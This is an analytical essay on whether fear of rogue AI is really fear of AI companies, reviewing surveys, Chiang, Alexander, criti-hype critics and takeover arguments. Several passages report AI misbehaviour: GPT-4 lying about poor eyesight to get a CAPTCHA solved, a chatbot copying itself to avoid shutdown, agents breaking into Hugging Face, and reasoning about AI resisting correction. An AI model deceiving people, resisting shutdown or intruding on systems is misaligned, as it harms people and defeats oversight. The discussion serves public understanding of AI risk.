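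Watching science fiction regularly also had no clear overall effect on support for AI. Brewer and colleagues questioned 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later, in September and October 2020, using the same three questions as Bingaman and colleagues. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the difference between how much the heaviest and lightest viewers' support changed was probably between −0.1 and +0.2 points on the five-point scale. A large effect is therefore unlikely, at least over six months. But the survey counted both *Star Trek*, with its helpful android Data, and *The Terminator* as science fiction, so opposite effects could have cancelled out.

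The effect may also depend on what else people hear about AI. Among people who followed technology news regularly, the model predicted a score of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who hardly watched any. Among people who didn't follow technology news, the predicted scores for the two groups were almost the same. Fans who often talked to others about new technology had a predicted score of 1.77, compared with 2.65 for fans who never did.

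Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage, which was mostly positive about AI in 2020, made the friendly robots seem more believable and the dangerous ones less so. They also suggest that the dangerous robots were more interesting to talk about. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers didn't test them. The three combinations of news, viewing and conversation that they examined added less than one percentage point to the share of variation the model explained.

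The two studies' samples also aren't independent, because Bingaman and colleagues' experiment was part of the first wave of Brewer and colleagues' survey. More than a quarter of respondents saw pictures of Skynet and Ultron during the survey. If they saw the pictures before saying what came to mind, the 11% figure for mentions of science fiction would be too high.

A story can also make a robot less disturbing. *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015) describes an experiment in which 75 people met Telenoid, a humanlike robot, after reading a short story, a factual leaflet or nothing. According to OnFiction (2015), those who had read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than the others. Mara and Appel expected this because they thought a story could give meaning to something strange.

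If the groups were equal, each had only 25 people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Finding a robot eerie is also different from expecting it to do harm. Still, the participants met a real robot, whereas most of the other studies asked about AI in general.

People who watch a lot of science fiction can support AI and still expect harm from it. Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves*, analysed a 2022 survey of 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images. People who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI art and also more likely to think that such programs would take jobs. A single score for or against AI would miss this combination. Perhaps these viewers expect AI to change a great deal, for better and worse.

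### Do stories move fear between developers and systems?

These studies don't show whether stories change whom people fear. None of them both measured opinions of developers separately from opinions of AI systems and compared people who had seen or read a story with people who hadn't.

| Study | When and who | Type of exposure | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara and Appel | Published 2015; 75 people | A story, a leaflet or nothing | How eerie and appealing one robot seemed |
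| Young and Carpenter | Published 2018; 1,000 Americans | Questions about films, asked before or after | Opinion of autonomous weapons |
| Bingaman and colleagues | March 2020; 1,936 Americans | Images and one-sentence arguments | Support for developing, funding and banning AI |
| Brewer and colleagues | March to October 2020; 1,205 Americans | How often people watched science fiction | Support for developing, funding and banning AI |
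| Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues | 2022; 1,035 Americans | How often people watched science fiction | Support for AI art and expected job losses |

The average score in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment doesn't distinguish fear of AI from distrust of its developers. Someone who trusts AI but thinks its developers are dishonest might oppose public funding for it, and so might someone who trusts the developers but expects the AI to escape. Both would lower the score. The experiment's materials also left developers out, since the pictures showed machines without their designers and the sentence about danger described only AI disrupting lives and ending humanity.

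Brewer and colleagues found that people who thought scientists' judgement deserved deference were more supportive of AI, and became more supportive over the six months. This deference was a stronger predictor than science fiction viewing. Both this result and the overlap between trust in companies and trust in AI in the AIMS survey suggest that trust in the people who understand a technology influences opinions of it. But people who defer to scientists may not respect technology companies as much.

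The blame experiments come closer, because participants read a very short story and then judge the AI and its developer separately. Lima and colleagues could raise blame for the developer by changing the reason an AI gave for its decision, so a writer can direct blame within a story by changing a single detail. But participants were judging an invented company, and a viewer can despise Nathan without thinking less of the people who run OpenAI.

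Research on political fiction gives some reason to doubt that distrust spreads so easily. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian stories, which typically have cruel or corrupt rulers. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it. By analogy, a film about a reckless AI executive might make viewers more tolerant of drastic action against AI companies without making them trust the companies any less. This is only a guess, because most people already have firm views about politicians, while in early 2026 many Americans had no opinion of most AI companies and may therefore be easier to sway.

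### Do countries with different stories have different fears?

If stories change whom people fear, countries with different stories might have different fears. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) compares France, India, Japan and the United States, using surveys of about 510 people in each country. The surveys ran in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release.

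Respondents said which of four kinds of story about AI in war had most influenced their thinking: stories about smarter weapons (which the researchers call "dominance"), an AI that overthrows its creators ("uprising"), machines that raise doubts about what it means to be human, or machines as companions. Stories about smarter weapons came first in all four countries. Uprising stories came second everywhere except Japan, where 34% said that none of the stories had influenced them, compared with 9% in India.

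Dominance, one of Cave and Dihal's four hopes, is the story most relevant to distrust of people, because the danger comes from whoever commands the weapons. Bode and colleagues found little sign of hope in what people wrote about it. According to the description, however, such weapons could "both attack and protect the humans which created them". Some respondents may have thought this meant the weapons could attack their creators, which is closer to an uprising.

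| Country | Said that popular culture had influenced their view of regulating AI weapons | Stories they mentioned | Typical concerns in their own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 39% | A Swedish television series; Asimov's laws | Losing control of AI; misuse by power-hungry people |
| India | 57% | *Robot*, *2.0* and *Ra-one* | Risks, but also benefits for the army |
| Japan | No majority; 51% were unsure | Anime, mostly without titles | War itself; AI beyond human control |
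| United States | 51% | *The Terminator* and similar films | Misuse by the wrong people; unreliable technology |

Bode and colleagues conclude that most respondents in France, India and the United States felt influenced, but only 39% of French respondents did. They used the survey to explore how people interpret these stories, and say it can't establish causes.

Respondents' views of AI in war didn't closely match the stories popular in their countries. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named popular works, mostly films. The three they named most often include plots much like those of American films about rogue machines, yet Indians were the most positive about AI in war. Japan has some of the best-loved friendly robots in fiction, including Astro Boy, but Japanese respondents were overwhelmingly negative. Japan's history seems to explain their answers better than its fiction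 does. Some said they opposed all war, and one cited the country's pacifist constitution.

The Indian result may be unreliable, because respondents answered in English and 15% of the answers to the final question were unusable, some apparently written by AI. Kelley and colleagues also warn that people on Indian survey panels are especially likely to give answers they think will please. But other surveys are consistent with the result. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, only 9% of Indians expressed worry when describing their feelings about AI, compared with 30% of Americans. In a 2020 Ipsos poll that Bode and colleagues cite, India was the only country where a majority supported autonomous weapons.

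The survey also shows that people can fear humans even when a film has given them an image of a killer machine. Many Americans worried about "malice", the researchers' term for bad people using AI. One wrote, "One powerful person having control of weaponised AI could be very dangerous." Bode and colleagues think the Terminator may be less influential than people assume. They don't report how many respondents feared people and how many feared machines, so we can't tell which fear was more common. Most of the people respondents described were users of weapons, not developers.

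A few respondents explained how fiction had affected their views. One French viewer of the Swedish series *Real Humans* said it had taught them that laws were needed against "the abuses of AI as well as human ones". Another respondent cited Asimov's Three Laws and was distressed that "the military lobby" was prepared to break them. Asimov wanted to calm people's fear of robots, but this reader used his laws as a reason to distrust humans. These answers are isolated, and in every country at least four in ten people couldn't say how popular culture had influenced them. Still, the answers show that a story about machines can direct a person's attention to the people behind the machines.

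### Why is this so hard to test?

People choose what they watch, so viewing and attitudes can be linked even if films change nobody's mind. Someone already anxious about AI may seek out dark films about it or avoid them, and someone who loves technology may watch any film with a robot in it. Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring change in the same people, but something else, such as a new job in technology, could still affect both what a person watches and what they think of AI.

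Experiments avoid this problem by deciding who sees what. But almost every participant has already seen or heard about a film in which machines rebel, so an experiment can measure only the effect of one more film, which may be tiny even if the first few had a large effect. If *The Terminator* had made the whole American public more afraid in 1984, comparing fans with other people today might show no difference, because the other people know the story too.

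Any distrust of AI companies that a film creates may also fade within days. Bingaman and colleagues measured opinions straight after showing people the images, and they call for research on whether such effects last and whether repeated exposure strengthens them.

Attitudes to technology that doesn't exist yet are difficult to measure. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) discuss how to run experiments on future technologies. They warn that participants may be poor at predicting how they would react, that the real technology may turn out differently, and that society may have changed by the time it arrives. They recommend studying narrow uses of AI that are nearly ready, such as a system that decides which patients doctors should treat first, rather than scenarios in which AI transforms civilisation. An AI that escapes everyone's control belongs to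 the second group.

Some of these problems matter less here because the aim is to find out whom people fear now, not how they will behave in 2040. But Rahwan and colleagues also point out that people fill the gaps in a vague scenario with science fiction they already know. If researchers ask how dangerous an advanced AI would be, one participant may imagine Skynet and another a better version of ChatGPT. Even people who haven't been given a story may therefore answer with one in mind. More detail would reduce this variation but could also lead people to give the answers researchers seem to expect.

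A better experiment would show two groups different versions of a short film in which an AI escapes and does the same damage. In one version, the AI's designer ignores a colleague's warnings, and in the other she takes every reasonable precaution. A third group would watch an unrelated film. All three groups would rate real AI companies and real AI systems separately before the film, just after it and a month later. They would also take the trusted-builder test.

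If the film about the careless designer lowered trust in AI companies but did not change the results of that test, it would have moved people's distrust towards developers. The film about the careful designer might do the reverse. The study would need more than 500 people per group to reliably detect a difference as small as the one between Bingaman and colleagues' two sentences.

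## Is fear of a rogue AI really fear of the people who build it?

Some fear of a rogue AI probably is fear of the people who build it, but nobody has shown that all of it is. People who think so usually point out that the rogue machine behaves like the companies that warn about it, or that stories about it help those companies. Others reply that a very capable AI could escape from even the most careful people in the field.

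What causes a fear, what the person fears and whether the danger is real are separate questions. A boy may be afraid of dogs only because his grandmother warned him about them. He still fears dogs, and the dog next door may or may not bite.

### Is the rogue AI a portrait of a company?

Elon Musk once gave the example of an AI that picks strawberries. To pick as many as possible, it destroys civilisation and covers the planet with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang answered that technologists find this believable because they work for companies that behave the same way. His argument is roughly this:

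1. The imagined AI pursues one goal without restraint, never asks whether the goal is a good one and answers to nobody.
2. Technology companies behave like this too, because the market rewards growth and doesn't reward executives for stopping to think.
3. Nothing about superintelligence itself favours this picture. A superintelligent AI could just as well be a kindly genie, or a mathematician that proves theorems all day.
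4. So the people who fear such an AI have unconsciously modelled it on their own companies, and their fear doesn't reflect a real threat.

Chiang's examples of corporate behaviour include Uber, which persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings as drivers. He also finds it ironic that people hope to give machines a sense of ethics when they have failed to give one to Facebook or Amazon.

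The essay is about what Musk and Bill Gates fear, which may not be what a truck driver in Minnesota fears. Chiang later widened the claim in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. According to *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, he said that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He added that people would fear a new technology much less if the whole world were run like Denmark. This resembles the trusted-builder test, which imagines the same system in better hands.

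The wider claim is about the public, so surveys can test it. If people who fear AI mostly fear the companies building it, those who trust the companies should expect little harm. In the 2023 AIMS survey, people who trusted the companies more did expect less harm, but the link was weak. A defender of Chiang could say that people don't know what they really fear. That may be true of some people, but no survey could provide evidence against the claim in that form.

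The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote the best-known reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). His main objection is that a resemblance between two things doesn't show that one of them is imaginary. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible. He is also wary of telling people they are projecting their own faults onto something else. When a patient says her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she secretly hates them herself, then learn that the husband has been abusing them.

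Alexander also argues that companies resemble the feared AI because both optimise for a goal that leaves out most of what people value. Facebook's employees know that its users enjoy seeing friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. This answers Chiang's question of why a machine clever enough to outwit humanity wouldn't notice that strawberry fields everywhere are a bad idea. The machine might notice but have no incentive to stop planting them.

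He is right that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the worry before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had published a version of it in 1960. But Wiener's readers also knew about ruthless corporations, so the early date doesn't prove that nobody was thinking of a company.

Alexander barely addresses Chiang's claim that superintelligence could take almost any form. If that claim is true, it is odd that so many people picture the same ruthless one, and Chiang's explanation is reasonable. But if there are independent reasons to expect a capable AI to be single-minded, the likeness needs no psychological explanation. The argument therefore depends on whether careful developers could lose control, which Chiang's essay doesn't examine.

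The likeness can even be a reason to fear the machine. Chiang says that companies act without reflection even though the people who run them are capable of it. If an organisation full of people with consciences can behave this way, a machine with no conscience might too.

Chiang made a more modest argument in a 2023 essay for The New Yorker. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023) quotes a passage in which he compares AI to the management consultancy McKinsey and asks how to keep it from helping corporations make people's lives worse. In his argument, the software does what its owners want, and the owners are the problem. A person can accept this and still think that a future AI might escape human control, so the argument is not a reason to think that fear of a rogue AI is really fear of the people behind it.

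### Do frightening stories advertise AI?

Another group of critics thinks that talk of rogue machines is good for business. Put together, their argument is:

1. AI companies gain when people believe that their products are extraordinarily powerful.
2. A story in which an AI schemes or escapes makes the product look powerful.
3. It also draws attention to a future machine and away from what the companies are doing now.
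4. So anyone who repeats the story helps the companies, even if the aim was to criticise them.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel calls this "criti-hype". In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) complained about critics who accept a promoter's picture of extraordinary change and merely replace the benefits with dangers. "It's as if they take press releases from startups and cover them with hellscapes," he wrote. The blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* reprints a passage in which he adds that academics also do this, and win research grants for it.

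Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) gives an example of how such stories grow. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often said that GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, went online and tricked a human into solving it. The transcripts show that researchers told the model to hire a human and gave it a credit card, the name Mary Brown and an account on a site for odd jobs. The model did invent the excuse that it had poor eyesight. OpenAI's published account left out the instructions, and Quanta's essayist suspects the company omitted them because the frightening version is "the best advertising money can't buy".

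The other example comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. He told an audience in 2025 that a chatbot had copied itself to another server because it didn't want researchers to shut it down. The researchers had ordered the chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and told it that nothing else mattered. They had also given it a company email that explained how it could copy itself.

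The omitted instructions undermine Harari's story, because he presented the plan as the machine's own. They weaken Hinton's less, because he already assumes that a human supplies the goal. He told Quanta that any sufficiently intelligent system will work out that it must survive to achieve the goals people give it. But the researchers made the test very easy to fail by telling the system that nothing mattered except its goal, so the result reveals little about how a system would behave if told to be helpful and use common sense.

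Quanta's essayist concludes that there is no reason to fear that AIs will trick or destroy people to avoid being shut down, unless people tell them to. Three months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation suggests that nobody had ordered the attack, and the agents didn't need a will to live to carry it out. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and one of the sceptics quoted in the essay, had acknowledged a similar risk, saying that an AI with access to a bank account could do catastrophic damage even if it was "just role-playing".

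Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes the political version of the argument in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. Tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on the harm their products did, and he thinks AI companies fight it by talking about a much larger harm that hasn't happened. His evidence is mostly timing. A 2021 European Commission document listed no risk of societal collapse from AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president repeated the words of an open letter about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. However, ChatGPT appeared between those dates and could have alarmed politicians without any help from the companies.

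A claim can serve a company and still be true. Burglar alarm companies, for example, profit from fear of burglary, which is a real risk. It is sensible to give less weight to claims from people who profit from them, and to look for people with nothing to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk about AI's dangers without having to consider how this affected the company, and many academics signed the same open letter as the executives.

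The companies probably didn't plan it, either. Chiang rejects the idea, writing that if the warnings were a ploy, Mark Zuckerberg should have been issuing the loudest ones, yet in 2017 Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) adds that telling politicians your product may kill everyone is a risky way to avoid regulation. The paper isn't a neutral source, since one of its authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the idea of a publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He allowed in the same testimony (available on openparliament.ca) that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

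The accusation of criti-hype can also benefit a company. Meta had as much to gain from public calm about AI as its competitors had from public awe, and in February 2023 Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, recommended Vinsel's essay as an excellent account of how people magnify imagined dangers.

The warnings don't seem to work very well on the public, either as advertising or as a shield. Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages moved people to act, and those about extinction came last. In September 2026, after AI companies had called for a slowdown, most Americans still worried that the companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

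### Does talk of extinction make people forget present harms?

The claim that extinction talk distracts people is the easiest part of this argument to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, five about present harms such as bias, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times.

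The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The next experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop, and all the groups in it thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

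This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which a person who starts worrying about extinction stops worrying about deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the questions the experiments leave open. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. If talk of extinction was meant to crowd out ordinary regulation, it failed in California, though one state is a small sample.

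The experiments did not test whether talk of extinction protects developers. Hoes and Gilardi list 19 outcomes, including support for AI regulation and how powerful AI seems, but none of them is trust in AI companies or blame for them. One extra question on either would have shown whether a frightening headline about machines makes people more forgiving of the companies or angrier with them.

### Could careful developers lose control?

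The opposing argument is that having better people build AI would not be enough to make it safe. Wiener made this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 article in *Science*. He warned that if people use a machine they can't effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He added that a machine may act so much faster than people that they discover a mistake too late to correct it.

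Wiener's warning has two conditions, a wrong purpose and a machine nobody can stop. A wrong purpose alone is a common and curable problem. If a hospital's scheduling program cuts the average wait by pushing difficult cases down the list, the staff can switch it off and write better instructions. Swoboda and colleagues set out the further steps that could turn a mistake like this into a catastrophe:

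1. People can't state everything they want, so the goal they give an AI will be wrong in some way. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and forgot about food.
2. Whatever its goal, an AI is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and acquires resources. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.
3. AI may become far more capable than people, perhaps by repeatedly improving itself.
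4. When its developers see the mistake and try to correct it, the AI resists, because a corrected or disconnected AI would not achieve its present goal.
5. An AI much better than people at planning and persuasion would anticipate what they try and defeat it.

All of these steps can happen even when the developers mean well and work carefully, as long as they state the goal imperfectly.

Mitchell disputes the claim that almost any goal leads to a desire for survival and power. She told Quanta that if you ask someone for a cup of coffee, they don't try to accumulate all the world's resources first. She credits Chiang with explaining that people modelled the idea on corporations. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the same example to argue the opposite. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee, and points out that "you can't fetch the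 coffee if you're dead", so the robot has a reason to stop anyone switching it off.

Mitchell and Russell can both be right about their own examples. A person who fetches coffee has many other concerns, such as getting home on time and not being arrested, that keep the errand in proportion, while Russell's robot has no other concerns. They disagree about whether an advanced AI would be more like the person or the robot. Today's chatbots somewhat support Mitchell's view, since they usually understand what a request leaves unsaid, whereas Midas's wish was granted literally.

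Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid that difficulty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their account, developers train a modern AI rather than writing a goal into it. They adjust billions of numbers until it behaves well in tests, but nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it has acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet food because sugar supplied energy. Their descendants invented sweeteners that supply none. People can understand what the taste was for and still prefer the diet drink. An AI might likewise understand what its developers intended and still pursue something else.

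Yudkowsky and Soares think that having better people build AI wouldn't help as long as they used anything like current methods, which is why they put "anyone" in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Russell is more hopeful. He proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore let people correct them or switch them off. Developers still need to discover how to build such a machine reliably, so Russell differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly on how near a solution is.

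The comparison with evolution shows that training can produce the wrong desires, but not that it must or that the result would be deadly. Developers also have some advantages over evolution, because they can test a model for hidden motives and start again if they find one.

### If nobody can control it, is it wrong to build it?

A critic can accept the previous argument and still hold the developers responsible. If nobody knows how to control such a machine, people who build one are reckless, however careful they are. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, gives "don't build one" as the straightforward way to deal with an all-powerful doomsday computer.

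Swoboda and colleagues examine a broader version, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI can threaten humanity's survival only through human failings such as carelessness, ignorance or malice, so society should work on those failings and needn't spend much on AI takeover scenarios. Their counterexample is a case in which many researchers work separately and each behaves reasonably, but their combined results are dangerous. A defender can say that failing to coordinate is also a human failing. But if every bad outcome counts as a human failing, the argument applies equally to every technology, so it no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

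The objection about recklessness is harder to dismiss because it concerns one identifiable decision. Still, knowing whom to blame doesn't settle whom to fear. Even the best pilot in the country would be at fault for taking off into a storm that every forecaster had warned him about. His passengers could blame him for the flight, but they would be afraid of the storm, and a better pilot would not make them feel safer once they were in the air.

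The trusted-builder test separates these reactions because respondents must assume that people they trust build the system. Some may refuse to imagine this because they think trustworthy people would not build it. Their refusal shows that their distrust of anyone who would build the system comes from their beliefs about it.

Krueger holds a similar view. He told the Canadian committee that the heads of AI companies are desperate because they believe they are a few years from building something that scares them, and they would like somebody to stop the race. He faults them for assuming nobody can. He also says some carry on for money, and some people in the industry would be glad to see AI replace humanity. Someone who wants that outcome is dangerous even if the AI is perfectly obedient.

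### What can a story prove?

A story can't show whether AI will escape, because its writers decide what happens. In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people kept asking whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. A forecaster can say that one outcome is likely and another is possible, but a novelist has to pick one. Readers then remember that outcome almost as if it were a case from history, and start from it when they think about the future.

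Chiang would presumably agree that *The Terminator* proves nothing, but a danger's resemblance to the film is no reason to dismiss it either. The blogger skluug goes further in *AI Risk is like Terminator; Stop Saying it's Not* (2022), which argues that people who worry about AI should stop denying the resemblance. In the film, people put a powerful new computer in charge of their defences, and it decides that all humans are a threat to it. Apart from the time travel and the metal skeletons, that is close to the scenario many researchers describe. Denying the similarity leaves listeners confused about what the worry is.

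The two essays are compatible, because a film can illustrate an argument without being evidence for it. *The Terminator* shows a machine that resists being switched off, but to learn whether a real machine would, people need the reasoning about goals or an experiment. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* similarly said that the stories in books by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make the danger easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean "that's actually where the greatest risk lies".

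An experiment can also become something like fiction as people retell it. The test of GPT-4 really took place, but Harari's version leaves out the researchers' instructions and help, so people who hear it learn roughly what they would from a film about a cunning machine. They learn to fear the AI and have no chance to wonder about the people who gave it a false name and a credit card.

Fiction is no better as evidence about developers. Writers often need a careless, drunk or absent designer to keep the plot going. A viewer who has seen many such films may conclude that AI escapes because of bad designers, and that good designers would keep it under control. Latour's reading of *Frankenstein*, in which Victor's crime was to abandon his creature, encourages the same conclusion. It may be correct, but neither Shelley's novel nor *Colossus*, in which the designer stays and loses control anyway,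 can settle whether it is.

### Where do the two fears merge?

The table applies both tests to the positions above. In the first, the best people imaginable build the same system with today's methods. In the second, the real developers build a system that always obeys them. None of these writers took the tests, so the entries are inferences from their arguments.

| Who | What they fear | With trusted builders | With an obedient system |
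|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang | Companies that pursue growth at any cost | Mostly goes, if the builders are also free of market pressure | Stays |
| Kayser-Bril | Companies that escape regulation of present harms | Mostly goes | Stays |
| Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine | Fake information, and people who trust AI too much | Partly stays | Mostly stays |
| Wiener and Russell | A wrong goal in a machine nobody can stop | Stays, until someone finds a better method | Mostly goes, if people notice the mistake in time |
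| Yudkowsky and Soares | An AI with desires that nobody chose | Stays | Goes |
| Krueger | An uncontrollable AI, and people who race to build it | Stays | Partly stays |
| Newport | Damage by AI agents that careless companies let loose | Goes | Mostly goes |

Chiang's entry is conditional because he thinks the market weakens the good judgement of whoever runs a company. Replacing the executives with kinder ones would do little to ease his fear if the new ones faced the same investors.

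The obedient-system test is hard to apply to a wrong goal, because in one sense Midas's wish was granted exactly as he stated it. Most of the fear goes away because an obedient system would also stop when told to. Some might remain because, as Wiener pointed out, a machine can act too fast for people to intervene in time.

The last row refers to Cal Newport, a computer scientist who wrote about the Hugging Face attack in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* (2026). He expects more "cyber mayhem" of that kind if the companies carry on as they are, but he thinks it is entirely avoidable and does not expect a catastrophe. His sources have persuaded him that the companies' commitment to futurist ideas causes much of their irresponsible behaviour. If he is right, belief in superintelligence is dangerous even if superintelligence is a fantasy, because the belief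 makes developers careless with the systems they already have.

Newport and Krueger both distrust developers and expect AI systems to do harm, so they might give a pollster the same answers. But Newport expects harm from the systems because the companies are careless, while Krueger thinks the companies are reckless largely because of the harm he expects from the systems. If researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI, Krueger would have much less reason to criticize the companies, but Newport would still question whether they were using it.
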